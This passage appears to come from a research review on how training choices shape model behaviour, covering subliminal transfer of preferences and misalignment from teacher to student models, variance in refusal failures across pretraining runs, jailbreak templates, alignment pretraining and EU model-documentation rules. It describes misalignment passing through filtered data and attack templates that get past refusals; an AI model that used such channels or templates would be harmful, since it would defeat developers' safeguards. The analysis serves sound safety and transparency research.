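A toy network shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose it has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. Its output on number tasks is u + v, and its preference for owls is u. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises u to 1, which also raises its output on number tasks to 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains to produce that output. Gradient descent raises u and v equally, to 0.5 each, so the student's preference for owls rises to 0.5 without any data about owls. If the preference were u − v instead, the same training would leave it at 0.

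Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for models that share initial weights, and in their experiments they found no transfer between independently initialized models. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that traits such as a positive view of New York City can pass between model families, but through ordinary-looking text, which can carry more meaning than numbers.

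### Which starting point matters

"The same starting point" can mean the same trained model or only the same random weights before pretraining. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated the two using small base models. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated and control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the animal than any control was, and the median increase among those students, in percentage points.

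| What teacher and student share | Pythia, 160 million parameters | OLMo, 1 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same trained model | 97% (35.3 points) | 86% (9.6 points) |
| Initial weights only | 47% (6.0 points) | 37% (2.1 points) |
| Data order only (Pythia) or dataset only (OLMo) | 16% (1.9 points) | 48% (3.4 points) |
| None of these | 19% (0.8 points) | 37% (2.5 points) |

Transfer was more common than chance would explain in every row, so it doesn't require shared initial weights. Sharing them increased transfer in Pythia but had no clear benefit in OLMo. In both families, transfer dropped most when the teacher and student were no longer copies of the same trained model. As with refusal profiles, the particular pretraining run seems to matter more than the initial weights alone.

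Tang and colleagues also found that some Pythia models released as having different initial weights had started from the same ones, so they had to train new models to compare the effects of different initial weights.

The arrangement of the numbers mattered more in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, preserving only how often each number occurred. In Pythia, 40–92% of the transfer remained, but in OLMo only 5–36% did. In earlier experiments on larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the transfer.

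### How the student learns from the teacher

Askin and colleagues studied how misalignment transfers from teachers to students that began as the same aligned model. They compared three training methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the students gave misaligned answers. The teachers averaged 83.3%, and the original model 6.7%.

| Training method | Trained on varied everyday prompts | Trained on math problems |
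| --- | --- | --- |
| Student imitates the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher scores the student's own answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 71.5% | 31.8% |

In the second method, the student never trains on the teacher's text, so filtering that text can't prevent the transfer. In a test on a Qwen model, filtering the student's own answers didn't prevent it either. Much less misalignment transferred through math problems, although there were about six times as many of them.

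The training method can also change how much a shared starting point matters. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, teacher-student pairs built from the same model no longer had a consistent advantage.

Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's effect from the data's by having one misaligned model write the answers and another supervise the student. The student's pattern of misalignment across subjects and tasks followed that of the supervising model, while the data mainly affected how much misalignment the student acquired. To predict what a student will learn, a developer therefore needs to know which model supervised it as well as what text it trained on.

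### How far these results reach

In these experiments, the form of the training data could matter as much as its content. But most of the experiments used a few thousand examples, nearly all of them bad, and the results on format and length come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. None of the experiments tested whether reformatting a small part of a full post-training dataset would have a similar effect.

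The usual misalignment rate is also a crude measure. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. Models with nearly the same score on the original eight questions could differ greatly in which of these behaviors had increased. They trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of those differences may come from the random seed.

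## How far a recipe predicts a model's properties

Reading a model's training recipe is enough to predict some of its properties. The predictions are more accurate when recipes account for more of the variation between models. Chang and colleagues could estimate how much of the variation in refusal comes from recipes because their twin study included several pretraining runs of each data recipe.

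### Splitting the variance

A model's failure rate is the share of its answers to difficult harmful requests that the judge did not count as refusals. For each model, we can write

failure rate = overall average + recipe effect + run effect + post-training effect + measurement noise

The recipe effect is the distance between the average for one data recipe and the average for all models. The run effect is the distance between the average for models built on one pretraining run and their recipe's average. The post-training effect is the difference between models built on the same run, excluding noise from collecting only 20 answers per request. If these effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, so we can calculate each effect's share of the total.

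| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) | Share of variance | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data recipe | 3.5 | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 2.1 | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The shares, but not the standard deviations, include a correction for the judge's errors. Measurement noise had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points because each failure rate is an average over about 64,000 answers.

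The choice of recipe has the largest share, but the intervals are too wide to show that it matters more than the pretraining run. Much of its share comes from one unusual recipe, which kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational. That recipe's models had an average failure rate of 66.4%, while the averages for the other 24 recipes ranged from 46.4% to 57.6%. If we leave it out and keep the other effects the same, the share for the choice of recipe falls to about 28%.

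The shares also depend on the requests and the judge. The next table gives them without the correction for the judge's errors.

| Requests and judge | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult harmful requests, main judge | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Difficult harmful requests, second judge | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Plain harmful requests, main judge | 62% | 29% | 9% |
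| Harmless requests, main judge | 12% | 72% | 16% |

How often a model refused harmless requests depended mostly on its pretraining run. This refusal rate is the only property in the table for which the intervals for recipe and run do not overlap.

The share of variance due to the recipe also depends on which models are compared. All 25 recipes used the same architecture, model size and number of training tokens. If these had varied too, the recipes would probably have differed more and accounted for a larger share.

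### Why a rate is easier to predict than a list of failures

The twin comparison showed that the data recipe poorly predicted which requests a model failed to refuse. The recipe could still have a large effect on the failure rate. Suppose two runs of recipe A each fail on 30 of 100 requests, with only 20 in common, and two runs of recipe B each fail on 40. Someone who knows the recipe can predict how many requests a run will fail on without knowing which ones.

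Averaging over requests cancels many of the differences between runs. The correlations imply that a pretraining run typically moves the failure rate on a single request about 14 points away from the recipe's average for that request. If these shifts were independent, the average over 3,212 requests would move by only 14/√3,212 ≈ 0.25 points. The measured run effect is 2.7 points, which is much smaller than 14 but larger than independent shifts would produce, so some runs must refuse more often across many requests.

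An unusual enough recipe can also change which requests fail. Models from the recipe with the strict educational filter had an average correlation of 0.647 with models from other recipes, compared with at least 0.748 for each of the other 24 recipes.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

A developer who trains one model on each of two datasets can wrongly conclude which dataset gives the lower failure rate. Chang and colleagues made every such comparison among their models and checked each result against the averages of all six models for each recipe. The single-model comparisons were wrong 23.4% of the time, and still wrong 14.8% of the time when the two averages were at least two points apart.

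To see how more runs help, suppose the developer trains n base models on a dataset and post-trains each one with k seeds. The standard error of the average failure rate is

√(σ²_run/n + σ²_post/(nk))

With one model, the error is √(2.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.4 points (3.44 with unrounded inputs). With one post-training seed per base model, the error is divided by the square root of the number of base models, so three base models give 3.44/√3 ≈ 1.99 points. Halving the error takes four times as many base models, and reducing it to one point takes 12.

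When two recipes' true averages differ by 3.5 points, the difference between one model from each has a standard deviation of 3.44 × √2 ≈ 4.9 points. If the errors are normally distributed, the worse recipe will look better about 24% of the time. With three base models per recipe, this falls to about 11%.

Repeating only the post-training takes much less compute than repeating the pretraining too, but it reduces the error less. In this study, pretraining a one-billion-parameter model took about 745 GPU-hours and post-training it took about 30. Four post-training seeds on one base model gave an error of 2.93 points, while two base models with one seed each gave 2.43. Even unlimited post-training seeds would not remove the 2.7-point effect of the pretraining run.

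### The argument for strong path dependence

Path dependence covers both how much separate training runs differ and how long an early difference lasts within one run. Some alignment researchers think both effects may be strong. A network might settle early on one way of solving part of its task, and later training might build on that solution instead of replacing it. Two networks that settled on different solutions could then do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in unfamiliar situations.

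This would be partly good news for alignment. If important traits persist, developers could test for them midway through training, while the model is simpler, and expect the results to hold for the finished model. A small amount of safety training at the right time could have a lasting effect. But one laboratory's well-behaved model would be weak evidence that another laboratory's attempt to copy it would also behave well. To predict what a network will learn, researchers would also need to know which solutions it reached first, not just which solution is simplest.

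If path dependence is weak, results from one training run carry over to another. But a reassuring test result midway through training may be a poor guide to the final network, because later training can replace what the network had learned.

The strongest evidence for path dependence comes from experiments described earlier: the butterfly effect in small networks, the differences in refusal between pretraining runs, and Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protected refusals better when it came last.

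However, the protection that safety text provided nearly disappeared in a model that had already been trained for much longer. Chang and colleagues compared finished base models, so their results don't show whether the differences arose early in pretraining. Path dependence may also vary between stages, since fine-tuning is usually much less sensitive to small changes than training from random weights. It therefore makes more sense to ask how path-dependent a particular property is at a particular stage than whether deep learning as a whole is path-dependent.

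### The argument for predictability

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers will be able to predict important properties of training from basic principles. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics", after the branch of physics. They want to predict averages and other summary statistics rather than every weight, much as physicists can describe a gas by its pressure and temperature without following every molecule.

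The learning rate in a recipe can predict the largest curvature of the loss in the trained network. If a single weight θ has the loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh at each step. When ηh is greater than 2, this factor is below −1, so θ swings from side to side by growing amounts. In real networks trained on all their data at each step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays near that value. With a learning rate of 0.01, it should settle near 200. Researchers have found this pattern in several architectures.

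Scaling laws describe how a language model's loss falls as developers increase its size, data and computing power. Within a family of architectures, the loss follows a smooth curve, so developers can fit the curve to small models and use it to predict the loss of larger ones. But they still have to measure the curve, because no theory can reliably calculate its slope from the data and architecture.

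Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will not describe everything. They compare it to physics, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, the level furthest from physics. A theory that predicts loss or curvature therefore might not help predict which harmful requests a model will answer.

### Predicting test scores from design decisions

A more direct approach is to collect many existing models and look for patterns. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, recorded the design decisions behind 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024. They trained one set of statistical models to predict test scores from parameter and training token counts alone, and another that could also use details such as the data mix and the type of normalization. They then tested both sets on language models they hadn't used for fitting.

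The extra details reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. The table shows the average error in percentage points, with a simple guess for comparison.

| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens only | With other design decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
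| MMLU (general knowledge, with five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Details about the data were the most useful. Models trained on more code did better at programming, but those trained on more than roughly 20–25% code tended to do worse on language tasks. Architecture mattered less. After a correction for publication bias, models with RMSNorm scored only about 2.3 points higher on average than models with other normalization layers.

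These are correlations, and developers who make one choice often make others at the same time. To check two of the patterns, Liu and colleagues trained models with 460 million parameters on different data mixes. The results largely matched the predictions about code but only partly matched those about web text and truthfulness, because one measure did not worsen steadily as the share of web text rose.

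The study can't show how much of the remaining error comes from chance, because it did not count models that differed only in their initial weights or data order as separate models. It also recorded few details of optimization. It is good evidence that a fuller recipe improves predictions of average test scores, but it did not test safety, so it can't show whether the same is true of refusal.

### Do large models converge?

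If different recipes led to nearly the same representations, small differences between recipes would matter less. Simon and colleagues describe evidence that this happens. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same starting noise. As language models improve, their representations also become more similar to those of vision models.

Today's large models may resemble each other partly because their developers use much of the same internet text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks on datasets that overlapped by different amounts. They also trained pairs on identical images but for different tasks, such as recognizing shapes or digits. The networks' representations were generally more similar when the networks shared more data or more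 of the task, and most similar when they shared both.

Convergence in image classifiers has limits. Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the similarity between networks appeared in the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy stopped improving. They conclude that the similarity comes mainly from the images and the architecture, not from the final solution to the task. When they tested networks on 17 sets of unusual images, the early layers still matched closely, but the deeper layers diverged more as the images became less like the training data. Safety tests often use unusual inputs, so similarity on ordinary data may poorly predict similarity in those tests.

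Whether two models appear to converge also depends on the similarity measure, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. CKA may change very little when a network loses a feature, so two models could score as almost identical and still differ in a feature that affects refusal.

### Data content that predicted behavior

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model behaves. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. About 1% of one model's data consisted of added synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. They added documents about AI systems behaving badly to a second model's data and removed most discussion of AI from a third's.

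They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The added documents covered scenarios like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote none for the second set.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
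| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set of questions, and the model trained with the aligned documents did so 9% of the time. One fact about the pretraining data therefore predicted a large difference in behavior after post-training.

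Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, and their error bars cover different wordings of the questions, not different seeds. A 25-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, since the run effect in Chang and colleagues' study was only 2.7 points, although that study used smaller models and a different test. A more serious limit is that choosing between two written actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

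The content of the data didn't always predict the result. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text, although it had chosen them more often before. Stories about virtuous AI characters were also much less effective than documents about specific high-stakes situations, though a recipe could list both simply as "positive text about AI."

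### Choosing training settings for their effects

If training settings affect what a model learns, developers could choose settings to shape what it learns. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) make this argument about optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Researchers usually judge an optimizer by how fast it lowers the loss. Pascanu and colleagues think researchers should also consider which of the many possible solutions it tends to reach.

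In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits on three tasks in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Learning a new task often makes a network forget earlier ones. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes some account of how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, forgot less than networks trained with AdamW or plain gradient descent. Their representations also used fewer dimensions, even though all three optimizers started from the same weights. The test scores were averages over ten seeds.

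Engineers can also design an optimizer to make the finished network easier to compress. Suppose they multiply each weight's update by the weight's own size. With equal gradients, a weight of 0.01 then moves only a hundredth as far as a weight of 1. Small weights tend to stay near zero, so engineers can delete many of them after training with little loss of accuracy, though training may be slower.

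Pascanu and colleagues argue that every optimizer already favors some solutions, so it is better to understand this bias and use it deliberately. They are answering the objection that developers should let the data determine what a network learns instead of building in their own guesses. Their argument seems right in principle, but their experiments used only small networks and simple images. To use a setting deliberately, developers also need to know what it will do in their own model, and Siboni and Rostami's failed predictions about training order show how hard this can be.

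### Specific failures and later explanations

Predicting a model's average failure rate is different from predicting which attack will work on it. In part of their test, Chang and colleagues combined harmful requests with 91 attack templates, which are reusable wordings meant to get past refusals. The two models in a pair shared the same most effective template in 67% of pairs of twins, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same data recipe. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, their order was reversed in its twin 2.2% of the time and in a model from another run 25.3% of the time.

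Some failures carried over between runs of the same recipe. In three runs of one recipe, which produced 12 models, 4.7% of the difficult requests got past each of the 12 models at least 90% of the time. Across all 25 recipes, the 10% of requests that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run of the same recipe. An attacker who tests many requests on one run can therefore expect many of them to work on another. But a developer can't assume that fixing the worst attack on one run will fix the worst attack on the next.

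None of these failures was truly rare. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would probably not appear in 20 answers to a request, so the study can't show how well a recipe predicts failures that rare.

Explaining a failure after it happens differs from predicting it, because researchers can examine the finished model. Earlier work traced refusal largely to one direction in a model's activations. Chang and colleagues measured how far each request moved one model's activations along such a direction, then set the activations of a model from a different pretraining run to the same values for each request. Matching this one number per request moved the correlation between the models' refusal profiles about 49% of the way to the level for twins. When the researchers assigned the same numbers to the wrong requests, the profiles became less alike.

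About half of the difference between two runs therefore came from something researchers could measure in the finished models but could not tell from the recipe. The rest remained unexplained, and the experiment covered only one data recipe and one layer.

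## What model documentation records and omits

Outsiders usually rely on a model's documentation to learn how its developer trained it. The standard forms of documentation cover the model's data, size and intended use, but leave out many of the choices made in the training pipeline.

### What model cards and datasheets are for

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. A datasheet explains why somebody made a dataset, what it contains, and how they collected and processed it. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card, a structured summary of a trained model. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes model cards as covering intended use, evaluation settings, performance and limitations.

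Both formats mainly help people decide whether a dataset or a model suits their purpose. A hospital choosing an image classifier needs to know which patients it works poorly for, and probably doesn't care which library resized the training images. A good model card can therefore leave out most of what someone would need to repeat the training.

*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten model cards with 26 guidelines on AI ethics and three documentation frameworks, and drew up a list of 43 things that documentation should explain from all of these sources. All ten cards said something about the quality of the training or evaluation, but none described protection against outside attacks. The researchers recorded only whether a card mentioned a topic, so a card that gave two training settings could count as much as one that gave them all.

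Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, found that about a third of the 2.3 million models on Hugging Face in December 2025 had no documentation file (model card). They compared the existing cards with the "Zero Draft" templates, a proposed basis for an international documentation standard, by looking for shared headings and words. This method can show whether a card has a section on training data, but not whether the section is detailed enough to rebuild the data.

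Even when the information exists, it can be hard to find because section names vary. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face model cards, including 97 for usage information and 38 for training information.

Documentation is especially weak for models built from other models, such as by fine-tuning or compression. Lu, Qian and Jin (2026), in *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, examined 2,214 papers about small or derived language models. Of these papers, 90.7% gave at least one useful clue about the model's identity, origin or files, but only 6.1% gave enough connected information for a library to catalog the model reliably. In a check of 200 cases, experts could identify the exact parent model in 28% and its general family in 79%. The family alone is a poor guide to when a model will refuse requests, because refusals can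 differ even between pretraining runs that use the same recipe.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to keep technical documentation. The required contents, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page, include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and how the company obtained and filtered the data. The list doesn't name any of the pipeline choices discussed in earlier sections. A company could reasonably describe its tokenizer under "design choices" or leave it out, especially since the documentation only has to be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

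The EU's voluntary code of practice turns this list into a *Model Documentation Form*. The form is more specific but recommends short answers of 20 words on the architecture, 400 on the training process and 300 on data processing. Its sample answer on training mentions random initial weights, the Adam optimizer and the number of passes through the data, but gives no seed, learning rate, batch size or data order.

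The data-processing field lists tokenizing and augmentation as examples of what a company might describe. It gives tokenizing as an example of "normalisation", which here means putting text into a standard form and is unrelated to normalization layers. Its example of augmentation is back-translation, which paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. Another field covers software versions, but only for the software needed to use the finished model.

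Different readers see different parts of the form. Companies that build products on the model receive the answer about data processing, but not those about the training process or the reasons for design choices. The EU's AI Office can request any part it needs for its work, and national regulators can get information through the AI Office. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, regulators must keep trade secrets confidential, and the code only encourages companies to consider publishing their answers. The public is entitled to a separate summary of the training content. Models with a free and open-source license are mostly exempt from the documentation rules unless they pose a "systemic risk", the law's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

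The documentation duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

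Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists "the versions of relevant software or firmware" in the documentation for these systems. But the EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The article also describes a new complaint channel for companies that receive inadequate documentation about a model they build on.

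### What the transparency index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose to the public, using 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall may be because the researchers replaced many indicators and made some of them stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Six of the 13, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic model information such as size and architecture.

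The index covers architecture and data processing in more depth than the EU form. To earn the point for a detailed architecture, a company must give enough information for an outsider to build the model, which would include its normalization layers. The scoring notes, which appear in the report for IBM, include tokenization in a sample answer on data processing, but IBM earned that point with a list of eight steps that didn't include it. The notes generally exclude compression and changes of file format because these don't substantively change the data's content. If that exclusion covers JPEG compression, it leaves out a step that Stojnić and colleagues found can change what an image network represents.

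One indicator covers releasing training code, but according to the notes, the code "does not need to match the code used internally". A developer could therefore earn the point with code that resizes images or shuffles data differently from the code that trained the model.

The table compares how the two EU documents and the index treat each pipeline choice.

| Pipeline choice | Annex XI | EU documentation form | Transparency index |
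| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalization layers | General phrase: architecture | General phrase: architecture, in about 20 words | General phrase: architecture detailed enough to rebuild |
| Resizing | General phrase: data curation | General phrase: data processing | General phrase: data processing |
| Augmentation | General phrase: training methods | Explicit, as an example | General phrase: data processing |
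| Tokenization | General phrase: design choices | Explicit, as an example | Explicit, but only in sample answers |
| Data order | General phrase: training methods | General phrase: training stages; order within a stage omitted | General phrase: training stages; order within a stage omitted |
| Seeds and training software versions | General phrase at most: "other relevant details" | Omitted | Omitted |
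| Who sees the answers | Regulators, on request | Regulators, on request; customers see some fields | The public |

A high transparency score may not mean that a developer has disclosed much about training. When Mamirov and colleagues used language models to score the public documentation of 50 models, xAI received about 80%. In the index, xAI scored 14 out of 100 and tied for last place. The two studies may have assessed different xAI models, but their scoring criteria also differ. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 of their 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks, and only 2 to software frameworks and tools. In the index, 34 of the 100 indicators cover the data, computing power and methods used to build the model.

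### What an open release makes possible

A fully open release includes the materials as well as a description of them. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI released the training data, the code and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each stage. Outsiders could therefore check when the scripts turn on document masking, which neither EU document specifically requires developers to disclose.

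DataDecide also includes repeated runs of each data recipe. Chang and colleagues' twin study needed the models from those runs, and no written description could have replaced them.

Earlier checkpoints are useful too. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro needed them to test how the effect of safety text depends on how much training came before it. With only the finished model, they would have had to do the pretraining themselves.

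Open records can still be wrong, as researchers found with the dataset listed for one Pythia model and the initial weights of some others. They discovered both errors because they could compare the documentation with the models and data. Outsiders are much less likely to catch such mistakes if a company releases only a written description.

### Records that are hard to alter

Training software can make documentation more reliable by writing it automatically. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents a system that records when a pipeline processes each example, whether it uses the example for training or testing, and which version of the model is involved.

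To reveal later changes, the system computes a hash of each log entry, a short string of characters that changes if even one bit of the entry changes. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. The developer publishes this final hash on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to rewrite. If anyone then changes an entry, the final hash recomputed from the log won't match the published one.

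An auditor can check a single entry without seeing the others. With a million entries, the developer needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves roughly one. A company could therefore commit to a complete record of its data order when it trains a model and show parts of it to a regulator years later.

The hash only proves that nobody has changed the record since the developer published it. It would still match if the software had logged the wrong dataset or a dishonest developer had logged a false history from the start.

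Chen and colleagues' system also estimates how much each training example affected a prediction. At each of several checkpoints c, it multiplies two gradients and adds up the results:

influence of example j on example i = Σ_c ∇L_i(w_c) · ∇L_j(w_c)

Here w_c denotes the weights at checkpoint c, and L_i and L_j are the losses on examples i and j. A positive product means that a small training step on j would also lower the loss on i. But the system has to compute a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, so ten checkpoints would take roughly as much computation as ten extra passes through the data. Developers often make only one pass during pretraining. Chen and colleagues tested the system on a convolutional network and a medical model. For a large language model, keeping the plain log seems practical, but scoring every example does not.

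### What fuller records can and cannot do

Fuller records would make it easier to find the cause of a problem. If a string makes a model produce nonsense, a researcher with the tokenizer files and the training data can check whether the string is an under-trained token. Without them, the researcher has to guess from the model's behavior.

Better documentation would also allow more one-factor comparisons. To measure the effect of an augmentation, a researcher has to keep everything else the same, which is impossible if the original developer didn't record it. Better documentation would help studies like Liu and colleagues' attempt to predict test scores from design decisions.

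Replication is a weaker argument for keeping a complete record. Such a record would let another laboratory repeat the training and check average results such as loss. But even with the same seed, the retrained model can refuse a noticeably different set of requests, so testing it can't establish what the released model refuses.

For safety, testing the released model matters more than reading about its training. Documentation can still show which model the tests apply to. The EU form already has a field where a company that distributes a model's files can give their hash. If a tester publishes the same hash, readers can confirm that the results apply to those exact weights.

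### Cost, secrecy and length

The burden of documentation depends on what developers have to record. A list of software versions adds almost nothing, and even a complete log of the order of the training data is small. Six trillion tokens cut into sequences of 8,000 make 750 million sequences, and recording their order at four bytes per sequence takes about 3 gigabytes.

Repeated training runs cost far more. IBM estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. Two more pretraining runs would have added about $4 million, or 40%. For the largest models, repeating pretraining just to measure how much the results vary seems unrealistic.

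Companies also have reasons to keep their methods secret. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that xAI has gone to court to challenge a California law on training-data disclosure, arguing that disclosure would destroy the value of its training pipeline. This argument is stronger for some details than for others. Competitors could learn from an order log which data a company used and in what proportions, but they would learn very little from the name of a resizing filter. Companies could publish the less sensitive details and show the rest to regulators, who already have to protect trade secrets under EU law.

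Long forms can also fail because people lack the time to complete or read them. Mamirov and colleagues recommend a core of 20 to 30 machine-readable fields. Zhang and colleagues tested language models that write model cards automatically, which could save developers time. However, Zhang and colleagues note that research papers often leave out implementation details. A language model can't recover a seed or library version that nobody wrote down, and might generate a false one instead.

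It would be simpler to attach the files that the training software already uses. A configuration file is more exact than 300 words of description. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes a similar machine-readable list of a model's components, covering its datasets, code, hardware and data processing.

### What developers could add

The experiments in earlier sections suggest five additions to current forms.

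| Addition | What it should contain | What outsiders could learn | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preprocessing code | The code actually used, with library versions and the order of steps | Whether resizing caused aliasing, or normalization erased an augmentation | May reveal how the company filters data |
| Tokenizer files | The vocabulary, merges and splitting rules, with a description of the text used to build them | How the model receives numbers, typos and rare strings | Little, since many developers already publish them |
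| Order log | The sequence of examples, including packing, masking and changes of stage | What the model saw last, and which documents shared a sequence | Reveals the data mix |
| Number of runs | All full runs, including failed ones, and how the developer chose between them | Whether the released model is typical of its recipe | May be embarrassing |
| Spread across runs | Results from each repeated run, with a note of what varied | Whether a difference between two models could be due to chance | Requires more training |

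The number of runs matters because developers can release the best model from several runs. In Chang and colleagues' study, when only the post-training was repeated, the rate of failed refusals varied with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points. If a developer makes five such runs and releases the model with the lowest failure rate, that rate will on average be about 2.4 points below the recipe's typical result. The reported rate is accurate for the released model, but it is misleading if another company expects to match it by following the recipe once.

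A developer that can't afford to repeat pretraining could still repeat post-training or report how much results vary among smaller models. Neither shows the full uncertainty for a large model, so the developer should record on the form which stages it repeated and at what model size. If there was only one run, the developer should record that too, because a developer who compares two datasets by training one model on each can easily pick the wrong dataset.
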